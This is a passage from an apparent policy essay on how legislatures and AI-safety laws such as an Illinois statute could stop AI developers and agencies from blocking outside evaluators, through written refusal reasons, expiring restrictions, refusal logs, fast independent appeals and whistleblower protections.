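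The legal material in the 2009 House bill would have partly substituted for a lawyer. Members who already knew about a covert action would also have seen what the government's lawyers thought of it, including those who disagreed, without anyone new learning the secret. But this substitute works only if someone has written a dissent. While Yoo was the only lawyer in his office with access to the surveillance programme, no colleague there could have written one. An agency could defeat the rule in the same way by consulting a single friendly lawyer.

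Illinois lets developers restrict evaluators' notes because notes can be stolen. The worry is reasonable, since a good evaluator's notes pick out the weaknesses and might be more useful to a thief than the thousands of files they came from. The notes could stay in a locked room at the company, as Rockefeller's copy of his letter stayed in the committee's vault, under a rule that only the evaluator may read or change them. Charnock and colleagues suggest having a third party hold the notes, which would be better still because the evaluator could consult them after the project ended.

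A developer that supplies the computers might be able to read the notes anyway. Its staff might also answer difficult questions only in conversation, leaving the evaluator with nothing to confirm what they said. An independent security specialist could check the computers, but no rule can easily make the staff put their answers in writing.

### Reasons, expiry dates and a record of refusals

A body that refuses access should have to say why in writing, name the official responsible, and describe the harm that access would do. It should not be allowed to refuse because it thinks the overseer does not need the material, since that is for the overseer to judge.

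Written reasons for a refusal can reveal sensitive information to the evaluator, such as the existence of a new method for stealing passwords. The evaluator could receive a short version while an outside appeal body received the full one. A more likely problem is that every refusal would use the same vague sentence about security. In Illinois, a developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", an exception that a lazy or secretive company could interpret very broadly.

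Restrictions should also expire. A better version of the 180-day rule would let the President or a developer impose the first restriction but require someone outside to approve any extension. A dangerous secret might then become available because an official missed a deadline, but a warning two weeks before each restriction ended would make this unlikely.

The overseen body might close the project and reopen it under a new name, much as the Pentagon renamed Total Information Awareness. Congress avoided this problem in 2008 when it defined the surveillance programme by its dates and by who had authorised it. Illinois similarly counts the computing used for later modifications of an AI model towards its size threshold. A restriction could likewise apply to all modified versions of a model, so that a little extra training did not restart the time limit.

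A log of refusals would show whom a company turned away. The House bill of 2009 would have made the President record which members he notified and hand over that record within 30 days. Because a committee's membership is fixed, the record would also show who was left out. Anyone might ask to evaluate an AI developer, however, so its log would have to record the refusals themselves. Transluce already plans to publish the requests that OpenAI turns down.

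A count of granted and refused requests could mislead. If a developer granted 38 of 40 requests, its record would look excellent even if the two refusals were the only requests about its most dangerous project. The log should therefore record the subject of each request. Because the subjects could reveal a secret project, the public might see only broad categories while the appeal body saw the details.

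Companies could keep refusals out of the log by never answering requests. To prevent this, the rule could treat seven days of silence as a refusal. Section 306 of the pending intelligence bill would give the Director of National Intelligence the same period to answer a whistleblower. The rule could do little about a company employee who phoned an evaluator and suggested that a request would be unwelcome.

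### An appeal to someone outside the project

These rules need someone who can overrule a refusal. A committee of the company's board is the easiest choice, and the White House accord already calls for one at each company. Its members should know less about the project than the project's managers and have less reason to defend it. But they are still responsible for the company, and they would also suffer if a finding frightened customers. The executive branch's appeals panel for classification disputes has a similar weakness, because its members all work for the executive branch.

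A retired judge or a specialised public tribunal would be more independent. The tribunal would have to read the disputed material, perhaps with a technical adviser, which would make it another possible source of leaks. The added risk seems small, since a handful of people could hear appeals from every developer.

The obvious way to defeat an appeal would be to delay it. Transluce's first visit to OpenAI is due to last six weeks, so a tribunal that took eight weeks would decide the appeal after the visit had ended. The rule could require a decision within a week, or extend the evaluator's access by the length of the appeal.

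The tribunal might also defer to the developer, as many courts have deferred to the executive on clearances since *Egan*. The legislature could prevent this by requiring the tribunal to decide for itself whether the evaluator needs the material and whether security conditions would make access safe enough. On the narrow reading of *Egan*, Congress could do something like this for clearances too.

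An evaluator can appeal only over a project they have heard of. Illinois will help a little by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. State officials must limit these reports to personnel with a specific need to know, and the state, as the overseer, decides who qualifies. But the developer writes the summaries and could describe a project too vaguely for anyone to notice it.

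An employee might then be the only person able to tell the state what was missing. The Illinois law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who built the system but had no such duties would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
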